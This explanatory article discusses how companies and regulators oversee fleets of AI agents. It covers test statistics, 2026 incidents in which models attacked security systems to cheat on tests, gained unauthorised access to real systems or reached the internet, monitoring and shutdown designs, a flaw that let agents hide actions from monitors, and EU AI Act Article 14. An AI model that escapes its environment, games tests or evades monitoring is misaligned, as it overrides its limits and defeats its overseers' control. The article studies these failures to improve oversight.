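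If none of n independent tests fails, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After 30,000 clean tests, the company can expect fewer than one failure in 10,000 similar situations. That would be an impressive record for an employee, but a fleet taking 10,000 actions an hour could still fail once an hour. The company would need three million clean tests to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

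*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of this kind, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Each test gave the model a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. Zero failures in 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate of about 1%.

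Tests only cover situations that resemble the ones testers thought of. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests run by an outside organisation. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and added tests for the behaviour.

Operators can also log everything a copy does and rerun it from any point. Anthropic has been replaying the incidents it disclosed, with small changes to the environment, to find out why the models behaved as they did. Investigators of human accidents can't do this, because they have only one run of events and whatever the witnesses remember.

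But logs are useful only once a person or program reads them. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

A company that doubles its fleet of AI systems overnight can double its AI reviewers the same night, which it could never do with human reviewers. It can also use copies to attack its own defences. Before restarting its most advanced training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data.

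Copies can even help find better ways to train models. Anthropic had Claude work on reducing alignment failures and reported encouraging results. But it warns that the failures were narrower than those in real products, and that some may be too rare for any existing test to measure.

Copying seems to help overseers most with faults that are common or that they already know to look for. It helps much less with a rare fault that nobody has thought of, because every copy of the reviewer may overlook it.

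### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

Before the July attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every use of tools in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a system in which small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The investigators use more computing power and look at the whole sequence of actions. If they find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff.

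OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The second rule may matter more, because it makes doubt a reason to stop. In June, staff saw the warning signs and let the test continue. Even under the new rules, the activity could continue for an hour after detection, and in that time the example's fleet of 1,000 agents would take 10,000 actions.

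OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with enough hardware to run 1,000 agents without monitoring could therefore run about 830 with it. That is a substantial loss of capacity, but a small one compared with the loss from having people approve everything.

OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and paused some training for two weeks. For Astra, it extended monitoring to customers' use. The monitoring system can stop an action automatically, and users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may have to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks. OpenAI says a model now has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

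These changes did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again and resumed on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its safeguards for released products, but that they had not verified this.

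Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single protection, the set-up of the test environment. For most evaluations, it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It has now built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the reaction delay only for behaviour the classifier recognises.

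Anthropic had already faced a review backlog that spring. It was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide about each task the monitors flagged. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, which gave the reviewers time to catch up. It also rebuilt the process and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems.

Both companies have also agreed to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have, and that METR will publish its assessments. Outside evaluators can't watch every action either, but they can check whether the monitoring works and whether the company responds to its warnings.

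### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union has put human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

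- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person accepts 30% of false matches, both will accept 9% when their errors are independent, and more if both tend to be misled by the same resemblances.

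These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The Council of the EU gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 14 rightly requires a safe way to stop the system, recognises that human reviewers have biases, and asks for measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. But being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system.

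The article also sets no maximum reaction delay and no minimum number of reviewers. A stop button could satisfy the article's wording even if the system can finish a harmful action before anyone presses it. A regulator could reasonably argue, though, that such oversight isn't effective. Companies and regulators will have to work out for each system how quickly a person must respond and how much that person can check.

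Many of the fleets discussed here would fall outside Article 14 anyway, because writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use under the Act. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 probably would not have covered the tests in which the 2026 incidents began.
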